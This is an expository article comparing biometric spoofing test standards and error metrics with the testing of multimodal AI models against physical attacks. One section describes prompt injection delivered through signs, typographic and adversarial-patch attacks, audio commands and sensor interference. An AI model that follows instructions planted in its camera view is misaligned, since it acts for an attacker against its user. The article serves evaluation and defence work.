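# What biometric spoofing tests can teach the testing of multimodal AI against physical attacks

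## What is a presentation attack, and what is its equivalent for a multimodal model?

A presentation attack, commonly called spoofing, is an attempt to defeat a biometric system by presenting its sensor with a fake or altered body trait, such as a silicone finger, a photograph of a face or a recording of a voice. Biometric systems recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. Banks, phone makers and border agencies rely on them, so laboratories have spent more than twenty years working out how to test whether these systems accept fakes.

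Multimodal AI models, which take in images, video or sound as well as text, are now vulnerable to similar attacks. A printed sign, a patterned sticker or a sound from a loudspeaker can cause such a model to make mistakes. The attacker needs access only to a place within range of the model's camera or microphone, not to the model itself.

### How a biometric system works

Before a system can recognise a person, it must enrol them by recording a sample, such as a fingerprint, and storing a reference derived from it. Recognition then takes four steps. A sensor captures a new sample. A quality check rejects poor samples because, as the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch (2024) notes, a comparison is reliable only when both the stored and the new sample are good. Software then compares the two and scores their similarity. Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and accepts or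 rejects the match. The system checks one reference in verification, where the person claims an identity, and searches many in identification.

A presentation attack enters at the first step. The field's terms are set by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines the attack as a presentation to the capture equipment intended to disrupt how the system works. Presentation attack detection (PAD) automatically distinguishes such attacks from ordinary use. Some detectors check for signs of life, such as a pulse, a movement made on request, or the way skin and blood absorb light. Others check for traces of the fake. A detector can be built into the sensor or into software further along, and a complete system may contain several.

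The definition of a presentation attack depends on the person's intent, which no sensor measures. A note to the definition of PAD in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) states that detection cannot infer the subject's intent. A detector works only from signals, so it may confuse an attacker with an honest user who holds a finger badly. Honest use, called a bona fide presentation, covers every good-faith attempt, including attempts by people with little training or skill.

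The attack instrument is the thing shown to the sensor. It is usually an artificial object, but ISO/IEC also counts dead people's fingers and fingerprints altered by surgery or other means. A species is the class of all instruments made by the same method but with different people's traits. For example, ten gelatine fingers made from one recipe, each with a different person's ridges, belong to one species. They may not all succeed equally often, because both the batch and the copied finger affect the result.

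ISO/IEC's *Informační technologie* (2024), a longer text of the testing standard published by a Czech standards database, classifies known attack types. It separates static artefacts, such as printouts and masks, from dynamic ones, such as a video on a tablet or a replayed voice. Some attacks need no artefact, such as imitating a voice, forging a signature, or forcing a victim's real finger onto the reader. ISO/IEC rates this coerced use as the hardest to detect automatically, because duress produces few signs that a sensor can measure.

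Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, tested fake fingers made of gelatine, a cheap and readily available material, on 11 fingerprint devices with optical or capacitive sensors. The devices accepted them at extremely high rates. Some of the fakes were copied directly from a living finger. Others were made from prints left on glass, so the victim need not have cooperated or even known. The team also observed that suppliers usually did not disclose whether their products checked for fake fingers, and that ideas for such checks appeared only in patents. The experiment covered only those 11 devices, but it led laboratories to use gelatine fingers routinely, and ISO/IEC now lists them, with silicone and laser-printed fingers, in the minimum set of species for testing fingerprint devices.

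### Impostors and concealers

An impostor wants the system to take them for someone else. Often the target is one particular person, such as the owner of a phone or bank account, but sometimes any enrolled person will do, as at a door that opens for every employee. A concealer wants to avoid being recognised as anyone the system knows. Busch (2020), in *Standards and Challenges*, gives the watchlist as the typical setting, where a person on the list tries to pass a camera unnoticed. ISO/IEC adds the case of someone who is forced to unlock a device and wants it to refuse.

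An impostor's instrument and a concealer's must both look natural to the detector and pass the quality check. The impostor's must then match the victim's stored reference, while the concealer's should match nobody's. For concealment, a believable face that belongs to no one on file is better than a ski mask. The mask may not work, because a system that cannot extract usable features from a sample will ask for another or refer the person to a special procedure, and a concealer wants to avoid both.

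What counts as a successful defence also depends on the attacker. The defender wants a failed match when an impostor tries to pass verification, but a match when a concealer walks past a watchlist camera. ISO/IEC therefore requires evaluators to specify which type of attacker they considered in every evaluation.

### At the sensor or behind it

The attacks described so far happen in front of the sensor. An attacker can also feed false data into the system behind it, which the biometrics field calls a digital injection attack. In *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the European Committee for Standardization cites the ISO/IEC framework, which describes nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system. Presentation attacks occur at the first point and injection attacks at the second, where the attacker replaces the captured sample before the system extracts features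 from it.

If an attacker plays a deepfake video on a tablet and holds the tablet up to a camera, that is a presentation attack. If the attacker streams the same video into a remote identity check through a virtual webcam, a program that imitates a camera, that is an injection attack. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a proposal for an international standard, uses the second example. It also explains that the attacker needs partial control over the device, which is why injection attacks mostly happen on unsupervised phones and computers. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year for the international standard.

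The distinction matters for testing because the defences differ. A designer can defend against injection by authenticating the camera and encrypting the channel from it. Neither measure stops a silicone finger, which reaches the system through a genuine, working sensor. Tolosana, Gomez-Barrero and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection*, call the sensor probably the most exposed point, since the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

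Prompt injection, a term from AI security, means placing text or speech in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of its user's. Despite the similar names, prompt injection refers to the content of an attack, while digital injection refers to the route by which an attack reaches the model. If a robot's camera picks up a written order on a poster, the order is a prompt injection delivered by presentation.

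### Physical attacks on multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts several kinds of input and usually answers in text. It can describe a photograph, translate speech or answer a question about a video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides the process into three stages. An encoder for each kind of input turns the input Xᵢ into a list of numbers, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion step combines the lists into a joint representation, and a decoder turns that into the output Y. A vision-language-action model has a similar front end, but it outputs movements for a robot to carry out, based on camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".

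In much of the research on attacking such models, the attacker adds a disturbance δ to the input, so that the model receives X + δ, and keeps δ below some limit ε, typically so that people will not notice the change. A targeted attack looks for the δ that brings the output closest to one the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack only pushes the output away from the correct one. This assumes that the attacker can set the value of each pixel. Someone who sticks a poster on a wall does not have that control, because distance, angle, lighting and the camera's own processing determine how the poster changes the pixels. The poster may also be in plain view and still work.

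A physical adversarial input is an object, marking, light or sound that an attacker places in the world to make a model err, and that reaches the model only through its sensors. The comparison with biometrics is therefore closest for models that take input directly from their own sensors, such as those in robots, vehicles and smart glasses. It is weaker for a chatbot that accepts uploaded pictures, because files are its normal input and an attacker can alter one without going through a sensor. Physical inputs fall roughly into five types.

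The first is a written instruction on a sign, label or screen, which the model treats as though it came from the user. Jain and colleagues trace this weakness to the same ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful. Biometrics has no close equivalent, because a fingerprint reader does not follow instructions.

Text can also mislead a model without giving it an instruction. In a typographic attack, the written word contradicts the object that carries it. In the best-known demonstration, in 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and the company's image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack aims to make the model misperceive the object, and any wrong action follows from that.

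An optimised patch is a pattern, often garishly coloured, that carries no readable message. The attacker adjusts the pattern repeatedly until it makes a model err in the desired way, then prints it. Tom Brown and colleagues at Google published an early example in 2017, a sticker that made image classifiers report a toaster when it lay beside a banana. Computing such a pattern is easiest with full access to the model's parameters. Without that access, attackers query the model many times, or develop the pattern on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

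Attacks using sound played over the air range from an audible spoken command to a recording that people hear as music or noise but a model processes as words. The loudspeaker and the room distort the signal, much as distance and light distort a poster. Researchers have studied sound attacks far less than image attacks. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio, including attacks carried out entirely on a computer.

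The last family, interference with the sensor, exploits the physics of the device. A strong light can blind a camera or add false colours to its image, and a microphone may respond to ultrasound that people cannot hear. It is doubtful that this would count as a presentation attack in biometrics, since ISO/IEC restricts its standards to instruments shown to a sensor "that is operating properly".

The table sets the main terms of the two fields side by side.

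| Biometric term | Example | Nearest equivalent for a multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack instrument | One gelatine finger | One printed sign |
| Species | All gelatine fingers from one recipe | An attack family, such as signs that give orders |
| Bona fide presentation | An enrolled user touches the reader | An ordinary scene with no attack in it |
| Impostor | A thief opens the owner's phone | An attacker who wants one particular false output |
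| Concealer | A person evades a watchlist | An attacker who wants a person or object to go unrecognised |
| Digital injection attack | A deepfake runs through a virtual webcam | False images enter behind a robot's camera |

The second row is the loosest match. A species covers only fakes made by one method, while "signs that give orders" covers every wording, typeface, size and material. A closer equivalent would be one kind of sign produced in one way, with only the wording changed. The third row is also difficult to apply. Ordinary streets and kitchens are full of honest text, some of it phrased as commands, and a model cannot detect the intent behind a sign, just as a fingerprint reader cannot detect why someone presents a finger.

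### A case that belongs to both fields

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames and had people wear them in front of a camera connected to face recognition software. Some frames were designed to stop the software from recognising the wearer, which is the concealer's aim and which the researchers called dodging. Others were designed for impersonation, the impostor's aim, and in most of the test images the software identified a man wearing one pair as the actress Milla Jovovich.

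A biometric tester would call the frames an attack instrument, an object worn in front of a sensor to defeat the system's purpose, and an AI security researcher would call them an optimised patch, which the team computed with full knowledge of the recognition model. A gelatine finger works because it copies the victim, but the frames copy nothing, and this matters for detection. A guard would see only a man in garish glasses, and a liveness check that looked for a pulse would find one because the face behind the frames is real. The closest entry in the ISO/IEC classification is the synthetic instrument that an attacker derives by reverse engineering the system's coding methods, which need not resemble any human trait.

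Biometric testers have spent two decades agreeing on how to describe an attack instrument, count its successes and grade the attacker. Evaluators of multimodal models must do the same work with fewer shared conventions, and they may be able to borrow some from biometrics.

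## How does the biometric standard count errors?

After presenting hundreds of fakes to a sensor, a laboratory must summarize the outcomes in a few numbers, following the rules in ISO/IEC 30107-3, the biometric testing standard. The standard's second edition replaced the 2017 text in January 2023. A detector can mistake an attack for honest use, which may let an intruder in, or honest use for an attack, which inconveniences a legitimate user. Each mistake has its own rate, and laboratories must report the rate of missed attacks separately for every species of fake.

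### Three levels of evaluation

The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes three things a laboratory can test. A PAD subsystem is the detector alone, and the evaluator can see how it classifies each presentation. A data capture subsystem combines the sensor, any detector and the quality checks, and the evaluator sees only whether it captures a usable sample. If an iris camera captures nothing from a printed eye, the evaluator cannot tell whether a liveness check detected the print or a quality check rejected the image as too poor. A full system also compares the sample with the stored reference, and the evaluator sees whether it accepts or rejects the person.

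The same fake can therefore have three success rates. Suppose a tester presents gelatine fingers of one species to a reader 100 times, and the detector passes 40 of them. The quality check then rejects ten of those, and the matcher accepts 18 of the remaining 30 as the victim's finger. The species' success rate is 40% against the detector, 30% against the capture subsystem and 18% against the full system. People could truthfully quote whichever figure suits them, so every report must state the level tested and the product's configuration and settings.

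A fake that succeeds at one level may be harmless at another. *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case in speaker verification, which checks a claimed identity by voice. An attack may use natural-sounding speech that does not resemble the victim's voice. The detector will probably miss it, but a good matcher will reject it, so the detector's mistake does little harm. Missing an attack that nearly always fools the matcher is far more serious.

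### The rates for attacks and for honest use

For a detector, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector classifies as honest use:

APCER = 1 − (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₙ) / n

Here n is the number of presentations of that species. Res is 1 if the detector classifies a presentation as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as honest. If a tester presents silicone fingers 200 times and the detector flags 190 of the presentations, the APCER for silicone is 1 − 190/200, or 5%.

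The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest presentations that the detector classifies as attacks:

BPCER = (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₘ) / m

Here m is the number of honest presentations, and Res has the same meaning as before. The result depends on what the evaluator counts as honest use. ISO/IEC gives the example of a supplier that defines a proper presentation as one made with a clean finger. A laboratory could exclude everyone whose fingers are not perfectly clean, but real users have dry, dirty and worn fingers, which detectors are most likely to misjudge. The evaluator must therefore define honest use for the intended application and justify the definition.

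An APCER also depends on who ran the test. According to ISO/IEC, any value above 0% proves only that the species can succeed. A more practised tester might get a higher rate from the same recipe, and another laboratory may not reproduce the figure. For a security evaluation, ISO/IEC considers it valid to assume that the attacker always uses fakes of the best possible quality.

Sometimes a device does not react at all. ISO/IEC requires evaluators to define such a non-response, for instance as no image within five seconds, and to report its rate separately for each species and for honest users. They must also specify when a non-response counts towards the classification error, and this choice can change the reported error rate. If a device does not respond to 30 of 100 fakes and passes seven of the other 70, its APCER is 7% if the evaluator counts the 30 as detected and 10% if the evaluator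 leaves them out. A high non-response rate for attacks can be good for the designer, since an attacker learns less from no response than from a refusal, but a high rate for honest users means the device does not work for them.

The other two levels have their own rates. The table gives the main ones for verification.

| Level | Rate for attacks, per species | Rate for honest users |
|---|---|---|
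| Detector | APCER: share classified as honest use | BPCER: share classified as attacks |
| Capture subsystem | Attack presentation acquisition rate (APAR): share that yields a usable sample | Failure-to-acquire rate: share that yields none |
| Full system, impostors | Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR): share accepted | False reject rate (FRR): share rejected |
| Full system, concealers | Concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR): share rejected | False reject rate (FRR): share rejected |

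Concealers need a separate rate because they succeed when the system rejects them. Identification systems have equivalent rates based on whether the search returns the relevant identity.

### Why the worst species counts

A product tested with ten species has ten APCERs, and a buyer may want one. ISO/IEC advises evaluators to use the highest, among species up to a stated attack potential, which is a graded score of the effort an attack needs:

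APCER_AP = max APCER(s), over all tested species s with attack potential at or below AP

An example in the standard's introduction shows how much the highest APCER can differ from the mean. A laboratory tests two systems with ten species. System 1 detects every attack from nine species but none from the tenth, while System 2 detects 85% of the attacks from each species. System 1 has the better mean APCER, at 10% compared with 15%, but its highest APCER is 100%, while System 2's is 15%. ISO/IEC judges System 1 worse in a security analysis because an attacker who learns of the tenth species can get past it every time. System 1 would be the better choice if something prevented attackers from using that species. The calculation also favors System 1 if the tenth species needs more effort than the attack potential limit allows, because that species is then excluded and System 1's highest APCER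 falls to 0%.

One objection to using the maximum is that it ignores how common each attack is. In the example, let p be the share of attackers who use the tenth species. System 1 lets through a fraction p of all attacks, and System 2 lets through 15% whatever the attackers choose, so System 1 is safer when p is below 15%. If attackers chose among the ten species at random, p would be 10% and System 1 would be safer. ISO/IEC acknowledges that attackers who know less than the laboratory, and who pick their instruments at random or because they are easy to make, would achieve a lower rate than the maximum.

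The difficulty with this objection is that p can change. Once someone publishes the tenth recipe, attackers have a strong reason to switch to it, and p may approach 100%. Past frequencies are also hard to establish. Kinnunen and colleagues argue that nobody can determine the true frequency of spoofing, because anyone who could detect and count every attack would have little need for research on detecting them. Attackers may also use species that the laboratory never tried, in which case the worst result among the tested species is a more reliable guide than the average.

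The objection is stronger where attackers are unskilled and unlikely to learn, or where two products do equally badly on their worst species but differ on the rest. The maximum is also hard to compare between laboratories. Testing more species can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a thorough laboratory will tend to report a worse figure than a careless one. Buyers can partly correct for both problems because laboratories must report the separate rates, while the maximum is optional. A buyer who knows which fakes its attackers use can weight the separate rates to match, but could not recover those rates from an average.

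### Moving the threshold

Many detectors give each presentation a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the two error rates against each other, with the APCER on the horizontal axis and the BPCER on the vertical axis. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold, and a better detector has a curve closer to the bottom left corner.

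A curve is awkward to quote, so ISO/IEC also allows evaluators to summarise a detector by its BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20 is the share of honest users flagged when the threshold lets through one attack in 20, an APCER of 5%. BPCER10 is the same measure at one attack in 10. Two detectors compared this way let through the same share of the tested fakes and differ only in how often they flag honest users.

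The standard's other worked example shows that thresholds matter as much in a full system. With a very strict matching threshold, a system has an IAPAR of 0%, so no attack succeeds, but it rejects 65% of genuine users. With a looser threshold, it rejects only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of attacks. Choosing by IAPAR alone would mean choosing the stricter threshold, even though it makes the system nearly useless.

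The 2023 edition therefore added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which is the sum of the two errors at the same threshold τ:

RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + FRR(τ)

The strict setting has a RIAPAR of 0 + 65 = 65%, and the looser one 41 + 1 = 42%. In a companion example, the scores of attacks and genuine users are further apart, and a designer adjusts the threshold to reach an IAPAR of 3% and an FRR of 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%. Where the scores overlap heavily, as in the first example, no threshold makes the system both secure and convenient.

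Real measurements follow the same pattern. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) tested a commercial face recognition system with 428 attack attempts in which people wore makeup to resemble a particular target. They varied the threshold and measured how many attacks matched the target and how many genuine pairs failed to match. These measures are closely related to IAPAR and FRR, respectively.

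| Share of ordinary impostors matched | Attacks matched | Genuine pairs not matched | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 6.27% | 6.27% |
| 0.01% | 2.10% | 0.08% | 2.19% |
| 0.1% | 6.31% | 0.03% | 6.34% |

The middle setting has the lowest RIAPAR. It lets through nine of the 428 attacks and almost never rejects a genuine user. The other two settings have nearly equal RIAPARs, although one lets no attacks through and the other rejects almost no genuine users. A bank would probably not consider these two settings equivalent. RIAPAR is useful for finding a compromise, but it counts a successful attack and a rejected customer as equally bad. ISO/IEC therefore requires the IAPAR and the FRR to be reported with it, so that readers can see how much each contributes to the sum.

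### The ban on averages

At the detector level, ISO/IEC is stricter and does not allow a conforming report to combine APCER and BPCER into one aggregate, such as the half-total error rate. The clause doesn't explain why, but a possible reason is that an average hides which kind of error a detector makes. A detector that passes 40% of attacks and flags no honest users has the same 20% average error as one that passes no attacks and flags 40% of honest users. An average can also make a useless detector look better than it is. A detector that passes everything has an APCER of 100% and a BPCER of 0%, so its average error is only 50%.

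Papers still report the average, usually under the name average classification error rate (ACER). In *Diff-IrisPAD*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (October 2026) presented a detector of fake irises that learns only from images of real eyes. They report an overall ACER of 30.52% in the abstract. In the metrics section, they note that ISO/IEC has deprecated the measure but that researchers still commonly report it for comparison with earlier work.

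Their detailed results differ widely between attack types, which the figure doesn't show. The team set one threshold, at which the detector flagged 11.19% of real eyes, and applied it to eight types of attack. The detector missed 0.98% of the type labelled artefacts and 4.45% of images of dead people's eyes, but 82.33% of patterned contact lenses and 82.73% of computer-generated irises. For the generated irises, averaging the 82.73% error with the BPCER gives an ACER of 46.96%. Under the worst-species rule, the main result would be an APCER of 82.73% at a BPCER of 11.19%.

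Sharma and colleagues pooled all 50,612 attack images to get an overall APCER of 49.84%, which is therefore an average that weights each type of attack by its number of images. The pool contains 10,247 printed irises and only 106 images of the type labelled "fake with add-on". If every type counted equally, the same results would give a mean APCER of about 37%, and the detector's ACER would fall from about 31% to about 24%. The overall figure thus depends partly on which images were available, and these may not match the attacks that a real system will face.

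Researchers still use the average, the ACER, because without it they cannot compare their results with older papers that report nothing else. Reporting the separate error rates as well, as Sharma and colleagues do, removes most of the harm for readers who check the tables, but not for those who read only the abstract.

### Weighting errors by cost

Speaker verification researchers have found another way to get a single number. They started with the equal error rate (EER). As the threshold moves, one error rate rises and the other falls, and the EER is the value at which they meet. ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech, ranked its entries by EER in 2015 and 2017. Kinnunen and colleagues found two faults with this. The EER described the detector alone, although a detector always works alongside a matcher. It also described a threshold at which the two error rates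 are equal, which suits few applications. A telephone bank, for example, has many honest customers and few attackers, and loses more from a fraud than from wrongly rejecting a customer.

They therefore extended the detection cost function (DCF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has used to evaluate speaker recognition since 1996. A DCF estimates the average cost of a system's mistakes. With spoofing included, it has three terms:

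cost = C_miss × π_tar × P_miss + C_fa,non × π_non × P_fa,non + C_fa,spf × π_spf × P_fa,spf

In each term, C is the cost of one mistake, π is the prior probability, meaning the assumed share of attempts that belong to that term's category, and P is the error rate measured in the test. The first term covers genuine users whom the system rejects, called misses. The second covers ordinary impostors whom the system accepts, who use their own voices and make no effort to deceive. The third covers spoofing attacks that the system accepts. Speaker verification researchers call both kinds of wrongful acceptance false alarms, although in everyday speech a false alarm would mean rejecting a genuine user.

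The evaluator chooses the costs and priors before the test to represent an application. The 2019 ASVspoof competition used the values below, and the *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) gives the same priors.

| Attempt by | Mistake | Cost C | Prior π | Weight C × π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Rejection | 1 | 0.9405 | 0.9405 |
| Ordinary impostor | Acceptance | 10 | 0.0095 | 0.095 |
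| Spoofing attacker | Acceptance | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Suppose that at a loose threshold a system rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 10% of spoofing attacks. Its cost is 0.9405 × 0.02 + 0.095 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 0.070. At a stricter threshold it rejects 6% of genuine users and accepts 0.3% of ordinary impostors and 4% of attacks, for a cost of about 0.077. The loose threshold has the lower cost, even though it accepts more than twice as many attacks. If the evaluator instead assumes that 10% of attempts are attacks, and divides the rest between genuine users and impostors in the same proportion as before, the stricter threshold has the lower cost, at 0.094 compared with 0.119 for the loose one.

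Raw costs are hard to interpret, so evaluators usually divide them by the cost of a trivial system that accepts everyone or rejects everyone, whichever has the lower cost. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) compares the trivial system to a door lock that opens with any key or with none. A normalised cost above 1 means the tested system does worse than the trivial one. In the example, accepting everyone would have a cost of 0.595, so the loose threshold has a normalised cost of about 0.12.

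The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), which the 2018 paper introduced, applies to a detector that screens speech before it reaches a separate matcher. It calculates the three error rates from each part's error rates. An attack succeeds only if both parts accept it, so P_fa,spf is the detector's rate of accepting attacks multiplied by the matcher's. A genuine user fails if the detector rejects the speech, or if the detector accepts it and the matcher then rejects it. Multiplying the rates assumes that the two parts err independently. Kinnunen and colleagues admit that this may not hold when both process the same recording, but they accepted the assumption because it allows different teams to build and test the detector and the matcher. In the competition, the organisers supplied a fixed matcher and the entrants only had to improve the detector.

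Some newer systems do both jobs at once and give a single score, which is not enough to calculate a t-DCF. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture-agnostic version for these systems. This version keeps the three terms but measures each error rate directly on the complete system, so it needs no assumption about how the parts interact. In the ISO/IEC standard's vocabulary, P_miss is then a false reject rate and P_fa,spf is an accept rate for attacks pooled over all species. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* specifies the a-DCF as that competition's measure.

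The weights can change which system looks best. When Kinnunen and colleagues rescored the leading entries from 2015 and 2017, some changed rank, although the best entry of 2017 stayed first. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) compares many versions of a fake-speech detector on data from the fifth ASVspoof competition. The version with the lowest detection cost, 0.117, is outside the top ten by EER.

The prior also determines how much any detector can lower the cost. On the 2015 data, Kinnunen and colleagues calculated that a perfect detector would reduce the cost from 0.1709 to 0.1660 if one attempt in 1,000 was an attack, and from 0.4061 to 0.1601 if one in 20 was. Two evaluators who assume different priors could therefore disagree about whether the same detector was worth installing. Since nobody can measure the true frequency of attacks, the prior remains a judgement, but a DCF makes it explicit,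 so others can recalculate with their own.

A published cost may also be lower than a user would experience. Many papers report the minimum cost, which uses the best threshold for the test data. Evaluators can find that threshold only because they know which recordings are fake. The actual cost, as *QBFF* (2026) explains, uses a threshold fixed in advance. Kinnunen and colleagues measured the difference for leading entries in the 2019 competition. Against synthetic and converted speech, one entry had a normalised cost of 0.037 at its best threshold and 0.326, almost nine times as much, at a threshold chosen on development data. Against replayed recordings, another entry's cost rose only from 0.0715 to 0.0718. They suggest that the replay cost changed so little because one simulation procedure had produced all the replay attacks, whereas many teams had made the synthetic speech.

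Habit influences the choice of error measure as strongly in this field as in iris research. Shim and colleagues strongly discourage the SASV-EER, a form of EER that pools ordinary impostors with spoofing attacks, so its value depends on how many of each the dataset contains. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) still reports it, alongside the a-DCF. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (November 2026) uses the EER as its primary measure and adds the 2019 form of the t-DCF so that its results remain comparable with older ones. For a second dataset it reports only the EER, because that dataset has no matcher scores from which to calculate a t-DCF.

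Cost functions do not replace the worst-species rule, because researchers usually calculate P_fa,spf from all spoofing trials together, which can hide a weakness to one species. In the standard's example of two systems, assume equal numbers of each species and a matcher that accepts every fake the detector misses. With the 2019 weights, the spoofing term is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 for System 1 and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for System 2, so the cost function favours System 1 even though its detector misses every fake of one species. An evaluator can correct this by entering the rate for the worst species instead of the pooled rate. The term then rises to 0.5 for System 1 and stays at 0.075 for System 2.

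## How many fakes, people and trials does a test need?

If a fingerprint reader rejects one silicone finger in all ten presentations, the laboratory can report an APCER of 0%. It can report the same rate if the reader rejects 15 silicone fingers in all 150 presentations. The larger test is much stronger evidence about silicone, but neither test shows how the reader would respond to gelatine.

### Sampling people and sampling fakes

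To measure how often a system rejects honest users, a laboratory can recruit people who resemble the system's future users and set quotas for age and gender. A second group recruited in the same way should give a similar rate. ISO/IEC recommends testing more presentations by honest users than the Rule of 30 requires. Under this rule of thumb, a test must record at least 30 errors before the evaluator can be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the measured one. That takes about 600 presentations if a detector flags 5% of honest users, and about 3,000 if it flags 1%.

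Testers cannot sample fakes this way because they cannot list them all. Any material that can carry a ridge pattern could become a fake finger, and age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all change how a detector responds to it. ISO/IEC considers it easy to define tens of thousands of species from current materials alone. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results would still not apply to new materials. Laboratories therefore choose species by judgement, and the rates they measure give no information about the species they leave out.

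Differences between species are systematic. If a fingerprint reader accepts 2% of silicone fakes and 30% of gelatine ones, more trials with silicone make the 2% more precise but don't measure the rate for gelatine. Variation within a species is random. For example, one cast may set badly, one victim may have faint ridges, or one tester may press harder than another. More trials average out this variation only if the laboratory varies whatever causes it. Pressing one fake finger against the reader 100 times averages out differences in pressure, but not a flaw in the cast.

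To help separate these causes, ISO/IEC distinguishes a species from a series, a set of instruments made by the same method from the same person's trait. If five casts of one finger succeed at different rates, the difference must come from how they were made or presented, because the ridges are the same. With casts of five different fingers, the ridges may also be responsible. Copying many people's fingers shows whether a method works generally, but it adds this source of variation.

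### Who does what in a test

ISO/IEC defines four roles. The test subject makes the honest presentations and, in some tests, deliberately abnormal ones. The source is the person whose trait the fake copies. The creator designs and makes the fake, and the presenter shows it to the sensor. One person may fill several roles, but some combinations spoil the result.

A sensor may pick up the ridges of the presenter's own finger through a thin fake. If the system has that finger on file, it may accept the real finger, and the tester would wrongly record a successful attack. In impostor tests of a full system, ISO/IEC therefore bars people from presenting fakes to the system while they are enrolled in it. Nor should anyone present a copy of their own finger. In tests of concealment, by contrast, the presenter must be enrolled, because a system's failure to recognise a stranger would not show that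 the fake had hidden the person's identity.

The standard allows one person to be both creator and presenter, which often makes sense because the maker of a fake tends to know best how to use it. However, the result then depends on that person's skill as well as on the recipe. A test with one creator and one presenter has a sample of one in each role, however many fingers it copies. The presenter hardly matters for some attacks. Anyone can play a recording to a phone, and ISO/IEC notes that a machine could do it just as well. Reports must state how many people filled each role, how much experience they had with presentation attacks, and who filled more than one role.

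### Searching before measuring

An attacker needs only one method that works repeatedly. ISO/IEC observes that testers don't need a very large number of presentations to establish whether an attack type succeeds reproducibly, and it describes a two-phase test. In the first phase, the evaluator tries a range of instruments. Any instrument that the detector mistakes for honest use goes on to the second phase, in which the evaluator tests it extensively, calculates its APCER and compares this rate with a fixed threshold. With the strictest threshold, 0%, a single further success is enough to exceed it, because the instrument has then succeeded twice. If an instrument falls short of the threshold, the evaluator should still try to refine the recipe or the way of presenting it.

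A short first phase can miss weak attacks. In ten independent presentations, a fake that works one time in 20 has only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 89% for a fake that works one time in five. Evaluators should also keep the two phases' results separate. Fakes reach the second phase partly through luck in the first, so combining the results would exaggerate the success rate.

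Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, a test protocol for phone makers, has a similar division. In the calibration phase for face recognition, testers present each species from many angles to find the position that unlocks the phone most reliably. In the test phase, they make all their attempts from that position, so the resulting rate describes the phone where it is easiest to fool.

### A worked design

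The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes signing in without passwords, sets out a complete test design in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Accredited laboratories follow this document when they test products for certification. A laboratory chooses 14 species, six that take little skill and eight that take more, and enrols 15 subjects. For each species, it makes one instrument per subject and presents each instrument in ten transactions. A transaction may include several tries and ends when the system accepts or rejects the claim.

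14 species × 15 subjects = 210 instruments

15 instruments × 10 transactions = 150 transactions per species

210 instruments × 10 transactions = 2,100 transactions in all

At the recommended maximum of 30 seconds per transaction, the presentations take 17.5 hours, so making the instruments is probably more work. Each subject supplies only one instrument per species, so testers cannot separate the effect of a person's ridges from the effect of a bad cast.

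A laboratory could choose 14 species that hardly differ, because the document counts two gelatine recipes as two species and printouts from each printer model separately. However, it must tailor four of the eight harder species to the product's technology and get the alliance's approval for its selection. It must also give the vendor the recipes well before the test, so the vendor has time to prepare for those fakes. This is another reason not to extend the results to unknown fakes.

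Before testing, the laboratory must check that its fakes are good enough copies to match the people they imitate. A fake can fail because the detector recognised it or because it was a poor copy, and the second kind of failure is little evidence of how well the detector works. Suppose a laboratory presents 15 gelatine fingers ten times each. Five are too smudged to match anyone, and the system accepts 30% of the presentations made with the other ten. The measured rate is 30 out of 150, or 20%, although a competent attacker would succeed 30% of the time.

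The FIDO Alliance requires a validity check on each fake or batch of fakes, for example on a similar system without PAD. The laboratory must then check the quality of every finished fake. It can score the fingerprint image the fake produces, or confirm that the fake passes verification on another system without active PAD. Android's rule is stricter. If a fake cannot pass with PAD disabled, the fake and all tests that used its species are invalid.

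The two protocols treat a missing response differently. Android leaves out tries in which the phone could not gather enough data to attempt a match. The FIDO Alliance counts a transaction without a usable sample as a failed attack. If the product does not react at all to a material, the laboratory may stop after three instruments instead of 15 and record a success rate of 0%.

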